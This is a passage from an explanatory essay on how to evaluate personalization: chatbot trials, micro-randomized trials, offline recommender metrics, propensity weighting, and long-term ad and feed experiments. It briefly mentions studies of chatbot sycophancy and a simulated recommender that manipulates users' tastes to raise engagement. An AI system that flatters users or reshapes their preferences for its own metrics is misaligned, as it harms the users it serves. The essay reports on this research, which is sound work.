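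Knowledge of the user can't explain the memory arm's difference in the first session, because the chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on and knew no more about its user than the control did. The difference must come from the instructions, and the researchers acknowledge in a footnote that these may explain it. The published prompt for the personalized arms told the model that very few of its answers should be generic, that it should match the user's tone and emotional intensity, and that it should avoid raising the emotional temperature. The control prompt contains none of these instructions, so the trial's comparisons between arms mix the effect of conversational style with the effect of information about the user. This also complicates the null results, since personal details might have made people feel closer to the chatbot while the more restrained tone made them feel less close.

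### Somebody else's profile

A fourth arm that filled the same personalized prompt with another participant's profile could have helped. The instructions and the amount of personal detail would stay the same, and only the fit between profile and person would change.

Researchers already use such *mismatched-profile controls* to test language models. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) uses one to study sycophancy, the tendency of an AI system to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. The researchers give the model the user's own profile, a mismatched one or none, and independently vary the preceding conversation. Some of these conversations are long analytical discussions unrelated to the profile, because any long conversation might change the model's behavior, regardless of who the user is.

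Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) found in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* that the choice of donor matters a great deal. Their model had to guess the category of a news article from its text and six earlier articles in the user's history. With the user's own history, it was right 79.4% of the time. The researchers then swapped in other histories without changing the model.

| History supplied | Percentage points below the user's own history |
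|---|---|
| A random user's | 10.1 |
| A similar user's | 3.6 |
| Assembled from other users' articles to match in category and wording | 0.9 |
| None, with a model trained to work without one | 2.3 |

The ten-point gap from the random swap overstates the value of knowing the user, because a random user's history is usually about other topics and the task is about topics. When the researchers supplied only the six category labels, with no article text, using the user's own labels rather than a stranger's still made a difference of 8.7 points, or 86% of the full gap.

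The random swap also scores 7.9 points below the model with no history. Most of the ten-point gap therefore comes from the harm of a wrong history, and only 2.3 points come from the benefit of the right one. The same would be true of people. If Ruth hated a homepage built for a stranger, we would learn that the stranger's profile suits her worse than her own, but not whether her own is better than none. A study with a mismatched-profile arm therefore also needs an arm with no profile.

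Even the smaller gaps may not carry over to new users. In a separate experiment, Romanova and colleagues tested the model on people whose data it had trained on and on people whose data it had not. The advantage of using a person's own history over a similar user's was 3.2 points for the first group and 0.65 for the second, with a margin of error from −1.1 to 2.2. Part of the apparent benefit of a user's history may have come from the model's earlier training on that user's data.

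Matching the donor more closely to Ruth creates another problem. A donor who resembles her in every relevant way shares her taste, so the service should do equally well with either profile, and a gap of zero would not be a criticism of it. The design can show which features of a profile the system uses, but it can't isolate the value of the profile being Ruth's. For most purposes, that isn't necessary.

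It helps to ask human judges about task quality and resemblance to the user separately. A profile can improve a text just by giving the model good examples to imitate, and if we asked only which version judges prefer, we would mistake that improvement for personalization. *Less Is Personal* (2026) compares outputs based on the target user's profile with outputs based on five kinds of replacement. Judges who don't know which is which assess separately whether the text does its task, whether it sounds like the user, and which version they prefer overall.

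### Randomizing each adaptation

A *micro-randomized trial* makes the comparison within each person's period of use. *Sample Size Calculations for Micro-randomized Trials in mHealth* (2015) proposed the design for health programs on mobile phones. The program randomizes each participant again every time it might act, which can be hundreds or thousands of times per person. *MCMTC*, a guide to choosing among experimental designs, gives the example of an app for people quitting smoking. Whenever someone who isn't driving reports how strong their urge to smoke is, the app decides at random whether to send a prompt. The researchers then check whether the person lapses in the next three hours.

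The trial estimates the following quantity, which *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) describes as conditional on availability and recent history:

*effect at time t = E[ Y if the app acts at t − Y if it does not | available at t, recent history ]*

Here *Y* is the *proximal outcome*, something measured soon after the decision, such as a lapse within three hours. *E* is the average over participants, and "available" leaves out moments when the app could not properly act, such as when the person is driving. Statisticians call the quantity a *causal excursion effect* because it compares two brief departures from the trial's schedule of randomization. Before time *t*, prompts follow that schedule, so the quantity is the effect of one more prompt on people who have already been receiving prompts at the trial's rate. It could be different in an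 app that sent twice as many. *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) adds that if the app might act again before researchers measure *Y*, the definition also needs a rule for those later actions.

A trial measures the effect of whatever it randomizes. In the smoking app, the trial randomizes between sending a prompt and sending nothing, so it measures the effect of prompting. In *Personalizing digital mental health*, participants received one of six kinds of therapy message or none each day for 60 days, and rated their mood three hours later. The results show which messages help and when, which is useful for designing a personalized service, but they don't show whether such a service works better than a generic one. To measure the effect of personalization, the program has to randomize between a tailored message and a generic one.

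A 30-day trial in *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025) came close to separating the two effects. Its 54 participants rated 941 messages encouraging them to exercise. Messages personalized by a language model averaged between 3.79 and 3.89 out of 5, and non-personalized ones between 2.62 and 2.76. The gap of more than a point is large, but it can be attributed to personalization only if the generic messages were equally well written. The result also has the weaknesses of any measure based on ratings.

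The effect of one treatment can also last into the period of the next, which is called *carry-over*. *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (2026) describes the standard remedy, a *washout period*, in which researchers wait for the outcome to return to its starting level before trying the next treatment. This works when they know how long the effect lasts, as they can with a drug that leaves the blood. But no one knows how long it takes a user to forget that an assistant once asked about her sick father by name.

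Researchers can test for carry-over. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) develops such tests for experiments that alternate between two treatments in blocks of time. The researcher proposes a limit on how long carry-over lasts, say three periods, and checks whether treatments from before then still affect the outcome. If the test finds no effect, carry-over may have ended within the limit, or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. The paper therefore advises setting the limit in advance, from knowledge of the application.

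A micro-randomized trial can miss an effect of personalization that carries over to later ratings. Suppose a user rates tailored and generic replies the same, but each tailored reply slightly improves her opinion of the assistant and adds 0.02 points to all her later ratings. The trial would find no effect, because it compares tailored and generic replies from the same weeks, when her improved opinion raises the ratings of both equally. A trial that gave one group only tailored replies and another only generic ones would find a gap of two points after a hundred replies.

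Something like this may have happened in *Personality as Relational Infrastructure* (2026), in which people rated messages about physical activity, some of which were tailored to their personality traits. Tailoring had no detectable effect on the ratings of individual messages, but people who received a larger share of tailored messages rated the messages as more personalized, appropriate and professional. The second result compares different people, and the ratings were retrospective, so it supports the idea that goodwill accumulates but doesn't establish it. Statisticians have started to extend the method to later outcomes, as in *Distal Causal Excursion Effects* (2025). For now, an evaluator who cares about the accumulated effect should also assign some people to one version throughout.

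### Did the algorithm personalize at all?

A system can also appear to personalize when it has only responded to noise. In *Did we personalize?*, Ghosh, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined this possibility in HeartSteps, a trial of an app for people with mildly raised blood pressure. Five times a day, a learning algorithm decided whether to send each of 91 users a suggestion to be active. It estimated the benefit of a suggestion from the user's step count over the next half hour. Every decision was partly random, with the chance of sending always between 20% and 80%.

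The researchers called a user "interesting" if at least 90%, or at most 10%, of the algorithm's forecasts for that user predicted a benefit from sending. Of the 63 users with enough data, 18 met this standard, but this alone does not show that the app had learned what suited them.

To find out how often chance would produce such patterns, Ghosh and colleagues built a statistical model of each user's step counts and removed any benefit of the suggestions from it. They then reran the algorithm from the beginning on these simulated users 500 times. In about 20% of the runs, more users looked interesting than in the real trial. The count of 18 is therefore not, by itself, evidence of personalization.

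The detailed results are more encouraging. For 17 of the 18 users, sending suggestions looked reliably helpful, and no simulated run produced that many such users. Thirteen of the 18 showed patterns that rarely arose in simulations of the same person, while the other five might be luck. The algorithm also seemed to have learned that suggestions worked better at times of day when a user's recent step counts had been steady. This pattern appeared in 39 of 60 users, again more than in any simulated run. The designers had also expected a user's engagement with the app to matter, but the pattern for engagement was rarer in the real data than in the simulations. *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024) applied the same method to an app that prompts people to look after their teeth, and found evidence of real learning in certain situations.

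The 17 users who benefited from suggestions almost all the time are weak evidence for personalization, since a fixed rule of sending often would have suited all of them. This is Totterdell and Boyle's objection about different users needing different settings. The finding about steady step counts answers it better, because the algorithm treated the same person differently in different circumstances. But the simulations test whether the algorithm learned, and users might have walked just as much without its learning. Finding out would require a comparison group on a well-chosen fixed schedule.

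## What can clicks, ratings and logs show about a recommender?

The experiments described so far need live users, but most researchers who design recommenders have only a record of what some company's users watched, bought or rated. They usually test a new recommender by offline evaluation, in which they hide part of that record and check whether the recommender can predict it.

Suppose the hidden part of Ruth's record is the five films she watched in May. A common score, NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), gives credit for each hidden film in the top ten or top hundred of the new recommender's ranking, with more credit for higher places. Splitting the record by date matters because, after a random split, the recommender may train on choices Ruth made later than the ones it has to predict. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that such tests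 can serve as a first filter, removing weak systems before a test with live users.

### What the record leaves out

Ruth's five May films are not a fair sample of what she would enjoy, because she picked them from what the old recommender showed her. If the new one ranks first a family drama that she would have loved but never came across, the test counts it as a miss. A recommender that imitates the old one will tend to score well, a bias that Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) warn about in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*. They give the example of MovieLens, which recommends films by comparing users' past ratings. Researchers routinely test on its public data, and methods that work the same way will probably look better there than they should.

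Live tests have a milder form of the problem. In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025) report from the games company Roblox that A/B tests often favour the existing version, because the new one has to work with data the existing one shaped.

A field experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms suggests that logs can miss demand for content users are rarely shown. In spring 2022 the platform slightly boosted the ranking of clips in which celebrities urged viewers to go to bed. The boost applied between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each user once they had been shown one clip. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, report that late-night use rose by 14.75% and that overall use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign. They think the recommender had been showing some viewers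 too little celebrity content to detect that they liked it, and that their reactions to the clips led it to recommend more. That is plausible, but the clips might also have given some viewers a new interest, and the later viewing would look much the same.

### Inverse propensity scoring

The standard correction gives more weight to ratings that had little chance of entering the record. Pollsters do something similar when young people answer half as often as everyone else and each young respondent therefore counts twice. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Recommendations as Treatments*, adapted the idea to recommenders under the name *inverse propensity scoring*:

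*estimated error = (1 / (U × I)) × sum over recorded pairs of δ(u,i) / P(u,i)*

Here *U* is the number of users and *I* the number of items. For user *u* and item *i*, *δ(u,i)* is the recommender's error in predicting the rating, and *P(u,i)* is the *propensity*, the probability that the rating is recorded. If a pair's propensity is one in ten, its rating is recorded a tenth of the time and its error is then multiplied by ten, so on average the pair counts once.

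A hypothetical service has 100 viewers and two films. Each viewer has a 90% chance of seeing and rating the heist film and a 10% chance of doing so for the drama. The record happens to contain exactly 90 ratings of the heist film and 10 of the drama. Recommender A predicts every heist rating perfectly but is off by three stars on every drama rating. Recommender B is off by one star on every rating.

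| | Error on heist film | Error on drama | True average | Average over the record | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A's corrected estimate is (90 × 0/0.9 + 10 × 3/0.1) / 200 = 1.5. The uncorrected average makes A look much better than B, although A is worse.

Schnabel and colleagues produced the same kind of reversal with more realistic data. They filled in a complete table of ratings for 1,683 films, so they knew every true rating, and then revealed about 5% of them, with high ratings more likely to appear. One set of predictions mistook some one-star films for five-star films. Another made the same number of mistakes with four-star films, which is less serious. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026. On the revealed ratings alone, they were 0.011 and 0.173, which made the first set look better, because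 one-star ratings hardly ever appeared. The weighted estimates averaged 0.102 and 0.026, matching the true errors.

The correction works only if every propensity is above zero. If the old recommender never showed anyone the drama, there are no drama ratings to weight, and A's estimated error falls to 0.

The evaluator also has to know the propensities. If she believes the drama's chance was 20% when it was really 10%, both recommenders appear equally good, at 0.75. A company can calculate the propensities when its software chooses at random what to show. When users choose for themselves, someone has to estimate them, and the survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) called this an open problem for selective exposure. Rough estimates may be good enough. In simulations by Schnabel and colleagues, weighting with poorly estimated propensities never did worse than not weighting.

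Even exact propensities can give a noisy estimate. By chance, there could easily be three drama ratings more or fewer than expected, which would move A's corrected error to 1.95 or 1.05. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of the number of pairs narrows the range to between 1.24 and 1.70 but adds a small bias. In *When Category Means Move*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested an extreme case on synthetic data, in which the old system rarely showed many of the items that mattered. A few heavily weighted records dominated the estimate, and the effective sample size was only about 5% of the number of records. Weighting with the true propensities gave an error of 0.052, against 0.021 for a crude adjustment that subtracted each user's average. Five times as much data per user roughly halved the error from weighting.

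### Random exposure and what it costs

An evaluator can avoid estimating propensities by showing people items at random. Early data sets of this kind were small. Yahoo asked 5,400 people to rate ten randomly chosen songs each, and Schnabel and colleagues had 290 online workers rate 16 random coats each from an imaginary shop. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) collected a much larger data set, *KuaiRand*, from the Chinese video app Kuaishou. For about two weeks, the app occasionally replaced one video in a user's list with a random one from a pool of 7,583, without users' knowledge. The data set has 1,186,059 random exposures involving 27,285 people. Every video in the pool had the same chance of being inserted, so researchers can test on these exposures without weighting them.

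Random exposure gave users worse recommendations. Zhang and colleagues looked at 12,472 of these users and 5,486 videos that appeared in both the ordinary and the random parts of the data. On average, people watched 34% of a video's length when the recommender had chosen it and 13% when it was chosen at random. An analyst with only the ordinary log would overestimate the general appeal of these videos by a factor of about two and a half. The ranking of the 38 content categories was less distorted, with seven of the top ten the same in both parts. The random videos may have appeared at different moments or in different positions, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment, but a gap this large helps explain why companies limit random exposure. *ACT* (2025) describes a less disruptive compromise, which puts just two random items in prominent places for a small fraction of requests, because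 shuffling whole lists can seriously degrade the service.

Scoring on random data also needs care. A KuaiRand user saw about 43 random videos on average, and a video can reach the top five of 43 far more easily than the top five of 7,583. *Debias Can be Unreliable* (2024) finds that, for this sort of reason, the usual scores on random exposures can disagree with scores from complete data. It proposes setting the cut-off from the recommender's ranking of the whole catalogue.

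A few data sets are nearly complete, and researchers have used them to check the ordinary hide-and-predict test. *On the Convergent Validity of Offline Evaluation Designs for Recommender Systems* ranks about a hundred recommender configurations twice, once by how well they predict hidden choices and once by much fuller feedback from users. For MovieLens, this feedback came from 51 people who said how interested they were in a large pool of suggested films. For Kuaishou, it covered nearly every combination of 1,411 users and 3,327 videos.

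The study measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The highest tau on MovieLens was 0.43, so the two tests agreed on the order of about seven in ten pairs of recommenders. The recommender that did best on short lists by users' own judgments came 40th of 97 in the ordinary test that agreed most closely with those judgments. Tau was negative under every design on the Kuaishou data, from −0.17 to −0.59, so a researcher comparing two recommenders would often have done better to choose the one with the worse score in the ordinary test.

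These figures show that a good score on hidden choices can be poor evidence that users would like the recommendations. They don't show that selective exposure caused the disagreement. The Kuaishou data had no usable time order, and the test treated the share of a video that people watched as a rating, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage. The 51 MovieLens users judged films that existing algorithms had suggested, so their feedback was also subject to selection.

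### What weighting leaves alone

Inverse propensity scoring corrects only for selective exposure. It assumes that each user has a fixed rating for every item, and it uses the uneven sample of ratings in the record to estimate the average of them all. If the old recommender changed users' ratings, the method gives an accurate average of the changed ratings rather than the original ones.

Suppose five months of heist films on Ruth's homepage have raised her rating of a typical one from 4 to 8. If the service then showed her films entirely at random throughout June, the log would contain the right proportion of heist films, but she would still give them 8, because random exposure measures her taste as it is in June. KuaiRand has the same limitation, since its users had already been watching Kuaishou's recommendations before the first random insertion. Weighting doesn't undo anchoring either.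 If a displayed prediction has raised a rating from 3 to 3.33, the formula weights the 3.33. Weighting also doesn't predict how tastes would change under a new recommender, which may be what the evaluator most needs to know.

### Simulating the loop

Researchers simulate users and recommenders together to study what happens over many rounds. Chaney and colleagues gave each of 100 simulated users a fixed set of tastes. In every round, each user picked one item based on how much they expected to enjoy it and how high it ranked in the recommender's list. Users chose the tenth item over the first only if it looked about six times as attractive. The researchers compared four ordinary kinds of recommender with a random one and an ideal one that knew what every user would enjoy. In some runs they trained the recommender once, after 50 rounds, and in others they retrained it every round from the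 tenth onwards, on data that its earlier recommendations had influenced.

They then paired each user with the one the recommender considered most similar and measured the overlap in their choices as the number of items both had picked divided by the number either had picked. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should like similar things, so they compared each result with the overlap under an ideal recommender. When the recommenders were trained only once, overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then returned to it. With repeated retraining, all four ordinary recommenders pushed overlap above the ideal, and it kept growing without making users any better off. The users whose choices had converged most also tended to benefit least from the service. In a preliminary test, weighting the data during retraining reduced the convergence and made users better off.

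Users' tastes never changed in this simulation. Their choices grew more alike only because the lists did. An analyst who found the same convergence in a real log could easily take it for a change in taste, but the simulation shows that choices can converge without one.

Later simulations give conflicting results about how the feedback loop affects the variety of people's choices. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, started from Amazon purchases and found that each person's choices became more varied while the population's became less varied. *The Diversity Paradox revisited*, which uses retail and music data, finds that each person's choices become less varied over time when users follow recommendations at a constant rate. Because results can change direction from one model to the next, simulations can show what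 is possible but can't establish what a given service is doing.

Better recommenders don't necessarily push everyone towards the same few titles. In *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), who all worked for Netflix, analysed 8.5 million of its subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept the original recommender, while the other received every improvement released during that time. The improvements shifted viewing from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, lowering a standard index of concentration by 1.2%. They also raised total viewing time by 0.37%. Both groups had personalized homepages, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of personalization itself, and it didn't measure anybody's tastes.

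### Forecasting a shift in preferences

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose using logs to forecast how a new recommender would change people's tastes, before anyone deploys it. They represent a user's taste at time *t* as a list of numbers, *u_t*, and an item as another list, *x*. The item's value to the user is the product *u_t · x*, which is large when the item matches the user's taste. The log records each list of items a user saw and what the user chose from it.

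The first step is to train a neural network on these histories. The network estimates a user's current taste from everything she has seen and chosen so far. An assumed rule then turns this estimate into the probability that she will choose each item on her next list, with better matches more likely. Training adjusts the network's estimates so that the rule gives high probabilities to the choices users actually made.

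The network can then simulate what would happen under a new recommender. The recommender offers a list, and the network estimates the user's taste and draws a choice. The simulation adds the list and the choice to the user's history, then repeats. Thousands of runs give a forecast of how a population's tastes would change.

To judge whether the movement is worrying, Carroll and colleagues compare it with a "safe" baseline. One baseline is the taste the user started with. The other is the taste she would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random, which they offer as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. The distance from a baseline is

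*D = sum over t of E[ u_t · x_t − s_t · x_t ]*

where *x_t* is the item she chooses under the new recommender, *u_t* is her taste under that recommender and *s_t* is her taste under the baseline. If Ruth's heist film is worth 8 to her by the taste the service has given her and 4 by her January taste, it adds 4 to the distance. A large total means that she values what she is watching mainly because her taste has changed.

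The last step is to train a recommender that avoids such shifts. An ordinary recommender is trained to pick items that are valuable by the user's current taste. The penalized one is trained to pick items that are also valuable by both baselines, with equal weight on all three measures.

Nobody can directly observe a real person's true tastes, so Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. These users' tastes drifted towards whatever would be convenient, given what they expected the recommender to offer. The researchers also made users with certain tastes more predictable and therefore easier to satisfy, so that a recommender could gain by moving users towards those tastes. They compared recommenders that maximized the value of the next choice with ones that maximized total value over time.

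| Recommender | Value by current taste | Value by initial taste | Value by taste under random lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Next choice only, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long run, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that measured only engagement would choose the unpenalized long-run recommender, which scored 7.49 by users' current tastes. But by the tastes those users started with, the value of what they chose was slightly below zero. The penalty made that value positive and reduced engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but it is about 30%, and few companies would accept it unless forced to.

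For these results, the researchers used the simulated users' true tastes. A real company would have to rely on the network's estimates, so they repeated the exercise with a network trained on 7,500 short histories. It still ranked the penalized recommender above the unpenalized one. For the penalized recommender, the true sum of the three values was 15.52 and the network estimated 15.15. For the unpenalized, manipulative one, the true sum was 3.36 but the network estimated 7.17, perhaps because that recommender moved users into states that were rare in the old logs. An evaluator who used such estimates to check a recommender against a fixed standard, rather than to compare two recommenders, could approve one she should have rejected.

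Real users would be harder to model. The method infers tastes from behaviour by assuming a rule that connects them. Carroll and colleagues tried a deliberately wrong rule and found that the estimates were nearly as good. They also found that a worse rule predicted choices less well, which would alert a careful evaluator. But even perfect predictions wouldn't show whether Ruth watches heist films because she loves them or because she is tired.

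Inferring from a log that someone's taste has changed is harder still. Ruth watches a heist film in March and another in April. The first may have given her a taste for heist films, or she may have liked them all along. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, traces this problem to work by the economist James Heckman in 1981. The old recommender makes the problem worse, because it offered Ruth the April film partly in response to the March one. If some of the films she was shown had been chosen at random, the log would help to separate the two explanations, though random exposure can't restore her old taste. Carroll and colleagues hope that logs from many different past recommenders will provide enough variety.

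Evaluators also have to choose a baseline for measuring changes in taste. A viewer's initial taste is a poor ideal, because she may discover documentaries and be glad of it, and a recommender that held her to her initial taste would prevent that. For an existing service, initial taste is also only her taste when the log began, which an earlier recommender may already have shaped. Random lists also influence taste, because they reflect the catalogue. If half the catalogue is heist films, the "natural" viewer is one who has spent months with a homepage half full of them. Carroll and colleagues accept that their baselines will flag some harmless changes and describe these baselines as a cautious first attempt. The forecast can show how far two recommenders would move a viewer from a chosen baseline, but not whether her present taste should be judged against it.

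## Why do short and long tests give different answers?

Evaluators need to forecast how a system will change its users only when they can't wait to measure the change. A *snapshot test* evaluates a system at one moment or within one session, while a *longitudinal test* follows the same people for days, months or years. The two can give different estimates of how large an effect is, and sometimes different answers about which version is better.

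A short test may measure users while a feature is still new to them. It may also end before they learn, for example, that the ads on a search page are rarely worth clicking. Some effects take time to appear. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, from Microsoft, gives the example of a price rise, which probably lifts revenue at first and loses customers later. Testing what happens when a system is removed can also mislead, because people may keep the habits and opinions they picked up from it.

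A long test has to follow the same people throughout, because a population can change as people join or leave, even if no individual changes. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) studied six months of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot assistant, including those of about 12,000 individual users. Each person's messages grew only 6–10% more complex, while the change across the whole population was about three times as large. Most of the population's change came from newcomers who had written differently from the start. An evaluator who compared April's users with September's might have concluded that the assistant was teaching people to write fuller requests.

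### Post-periods and cookie-cookie-day tests

*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) distinguishes the short-term effect of a change, which appears during an experiment, from its long-term effect once users have altered their behaviour in response. Google's advertising researchers were studying how people learn to click less on ads after seeing poor ones (*ads blindness*) and more after seeing good ones (*ads sightedness*). They found a way to separate this learning from everything else that happens during a long experiment.

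Running an ordinary A/B test for longer doesn't isolate that learning. Suppose version A of a search page shows a few ads and version B shows more. On the first day, users of A click on 10.0% of the ads they see and users of B on 8.0%, because the extra ads are less relevant. Three months later, the figures are 10.5% and 7.9%, so the gap has grown from 2.0 points to 2.6. Users of B may have learned to ignore ads, but the gap could also have grown because it is now December and people shop differently, or because engineers changed something that matters more on a crowded page. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang report finding it basically impossible to correct for such changes with a statistical model.

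Their first solution was a *post-period*, in which both groups get version A after the experiment ends. If the group that always had A now clicks on 10.5% of ads and the group that used to have B clicks on 10.1%, the 0.4-point difference must come from what the two groups saw during the experiment. The researchers also run a *pre-period*, giving both groups A before the experiment begins, to check that the groups behave alike.

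A post-period measures learning only after the experiment ends, which can take months. A long post-period may also understate the learning, since users can start to unlearn as soon as the page improves. The researchers' second solution, called *cookie-cookie-day*, measures learning while it happens. Google identifies most users by a cookie, a small file in the browser. One group of cookies gets version B throughout. Each day, the researchers also draw a fresh sample from a large pool of users who normally get A, and give them B for that day only. The figures below continue the invented example.

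| Share of ads clicked | Day 1 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|
| A throughout | 10.0% | 10.5% |
| B throughout | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| B for that day, A on almost all others | 8.0% | 8.3% |

On day 90, people in the last two rows see the same version, so the season and any software updates affect both groups. The groups differ only in their past exposure, so the 0.4-point gap between them is the effect of learning. The other 2.2 points of the 2.6-point gap between A and B, from 10.5% down to 8.3%, are B's immediate effect, which has grown from 2.0 points. Attributing the whole increase from 2.0 to 2.6 points to learning would overestimate its effect by 50%.

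Google tracked ten changes to its ads this way and found that users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. An exponential curve fitted reasonably well:

*share of the eventual change after t days = 1 − e^(−kt)*

The constant *k* sets how quickly users change. If users made half of the change in 30 days, a one-week test would capture about 15% of it and a three-month test about 88%.

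The quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on was the main cause of blindness and sightedness. The long-term effects were strong on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues say that both users and the business benefited, although a short test might have supported showing more ads. They also argue that the method isn't just picking up some peculiarity of people who keep their cookies for months, because that wouldn't explain why ad quality predicts the results so reliably.

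LinkedIn used the same design with members' accounts instead of cookies. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) varied the minimum spacing between ads, with about a million members in each fixed group. A pool of about 50 million others got the altered spacing 0.42% of the time. Members who saw more ads gradually clicked on a smaller share of them, but the effect of this learning was much smaller than the immediate effect. Most of the long-term effects were still developing after three months, mainly because members who rarely visited took longer to adapt.

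These designs could detect the changes that make users' verdicts unreliable, but adaptation makes their results harder to interpret. Suppose a film service compared Ruth, who has had a personalized homepage for five months, with someone who gets one today. Both would use the same software, but Ruth's homepage would draw on five months of her viewing, while the newcomer's would have almost nothing to draw on. Any difference in their ratings could come from the people or from the films they were shown. To rule out the films, the evaluator could ask both to score the same batch from every genre, as in the hypothetical test of Ruth's taste and standards.

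### Switching X's algorithm on and off

A field experiment on the social network X, formerly Twitter, suggests that a system's influence can continue after the system is removed. In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts they followed, newest first, while the algorithmic feed reordered posts and added some from other accounts. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The main sample was the 4,965 people who completed the final survey.

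Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers could therefore run two tests at once, turning the algorithm on for some people who were used to the chronological feed and off for some who were used to the algorithmic one. The table compares people who switched with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it.

| Difference in percentage points | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
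|---|---|---|
| Prioritizes issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on are statistically significant, but none of the effects of switching it off are. The switching-off test had about three times as many people, so a small sample alone doesn't explain its null results. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current news, switching the algorithm on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching it off would have needed an effect of −0.12 to fully reverse that shift. The estimate was 0.02, and its p-value implies a confidence interval of about −0.03 to 0.06, which excludes a full reversal.

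Part of the explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It promoted posts by political activists, and users who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative ones. Posts from those accounts then appear in the chronological feed too. Gauthier and colleagues checked this with a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. Among people who started on the chronological feed, seven weeks on the algorithmic one raised the share of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feed by 9 percentage points, a relative increase of 60%. Switching the algorithm off would therefore leave many of its effects on these users' feeds in place. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

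The experiment inferred the algorithm's lasting influence by comparing two groups, rather than by switching the algorithm on and then off for the same people. One group had chosen to avoid the algorithm, which was X's default. Reweighting the groups to match in age, education and other measured characteristics didn't remove the asymmetry, but they may still have differed in some unmeasured way, such as how much they like to be in control. Putting the newly exposed users back on the chronological feed for a few weeks, as in Google's post-period, would have directly tested whether the influence lasts.

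The best-known earlier experiment included only the "off" test. For *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, during the 2020 American election. They studied about 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users, and gave some of them a chronological feed for three months (Princeton SPIA, 2023). On Facebook, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 68.8% and uncivil posts fell by 43%, according to Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*. Yet the researchers detected no significant change in users' polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

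Facebook's users had generally lived with its algorithm before the experiment began, so both groups started with whatever effects it had already had on them. The "off" test therefore can't show that the algorithm had no effect in the first place, just as a pupil who gives up French lessons for three months and keeps her vocabulary doesn't show that the lessons taught her nothing. The test can show what three months without the algorithm does to such people, which is useful to know before changing the feed.

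The X experiment doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm changed attitudes, either. It took place three years later, on a different platform whose owner had political views of his own, and the researchers worked independently of the company. The two studies also agree more than their headlines suggest. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on party loyalty or on hostility between parties, whichever way people switched. They did find changes in views on current issues, which may be easier to change in seven weeks.

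### Long holdout groups

A company can avoid the problem of earlier exposure by keeping some people off a feature from the day they join. Since 2013, Facebook has randomly assigned some new accounts to a *holdout group* that sees almost no ads. By 2022, the group contained 0.5% of the site's 2.9 billion users, or about 14.5 million people.

In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues used this group to estimate how much ads reduce Facebook's value to its users. They surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries, some with ads and some without. They made each person one offer of money, between $5 and $100 in the United States, to stop using Facebook for a month, and honoured a random 2% of people's choices. The median valuation was $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study would probably have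 detected a true difference of more than $3.18. People with ads also spent 9.4% less time on the site, so an evaluator who used time as a proxy for value would have concluded that ads made Facebook noticeably worse.

The survey included only people who had used Facebook in the previous 30 days. If ads had driven away the most irritated users, the survey would have missed them, and the group with ads would seem more contented than the original group. A holdout also doesn't prevent response shift. After years of ads, people may expect less of a website and value it just as highly. The study can't show the effect of personalization, because the researchers didn't vary how much personal data Facebook used to choose the ads.

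### Predicting the long run from the short

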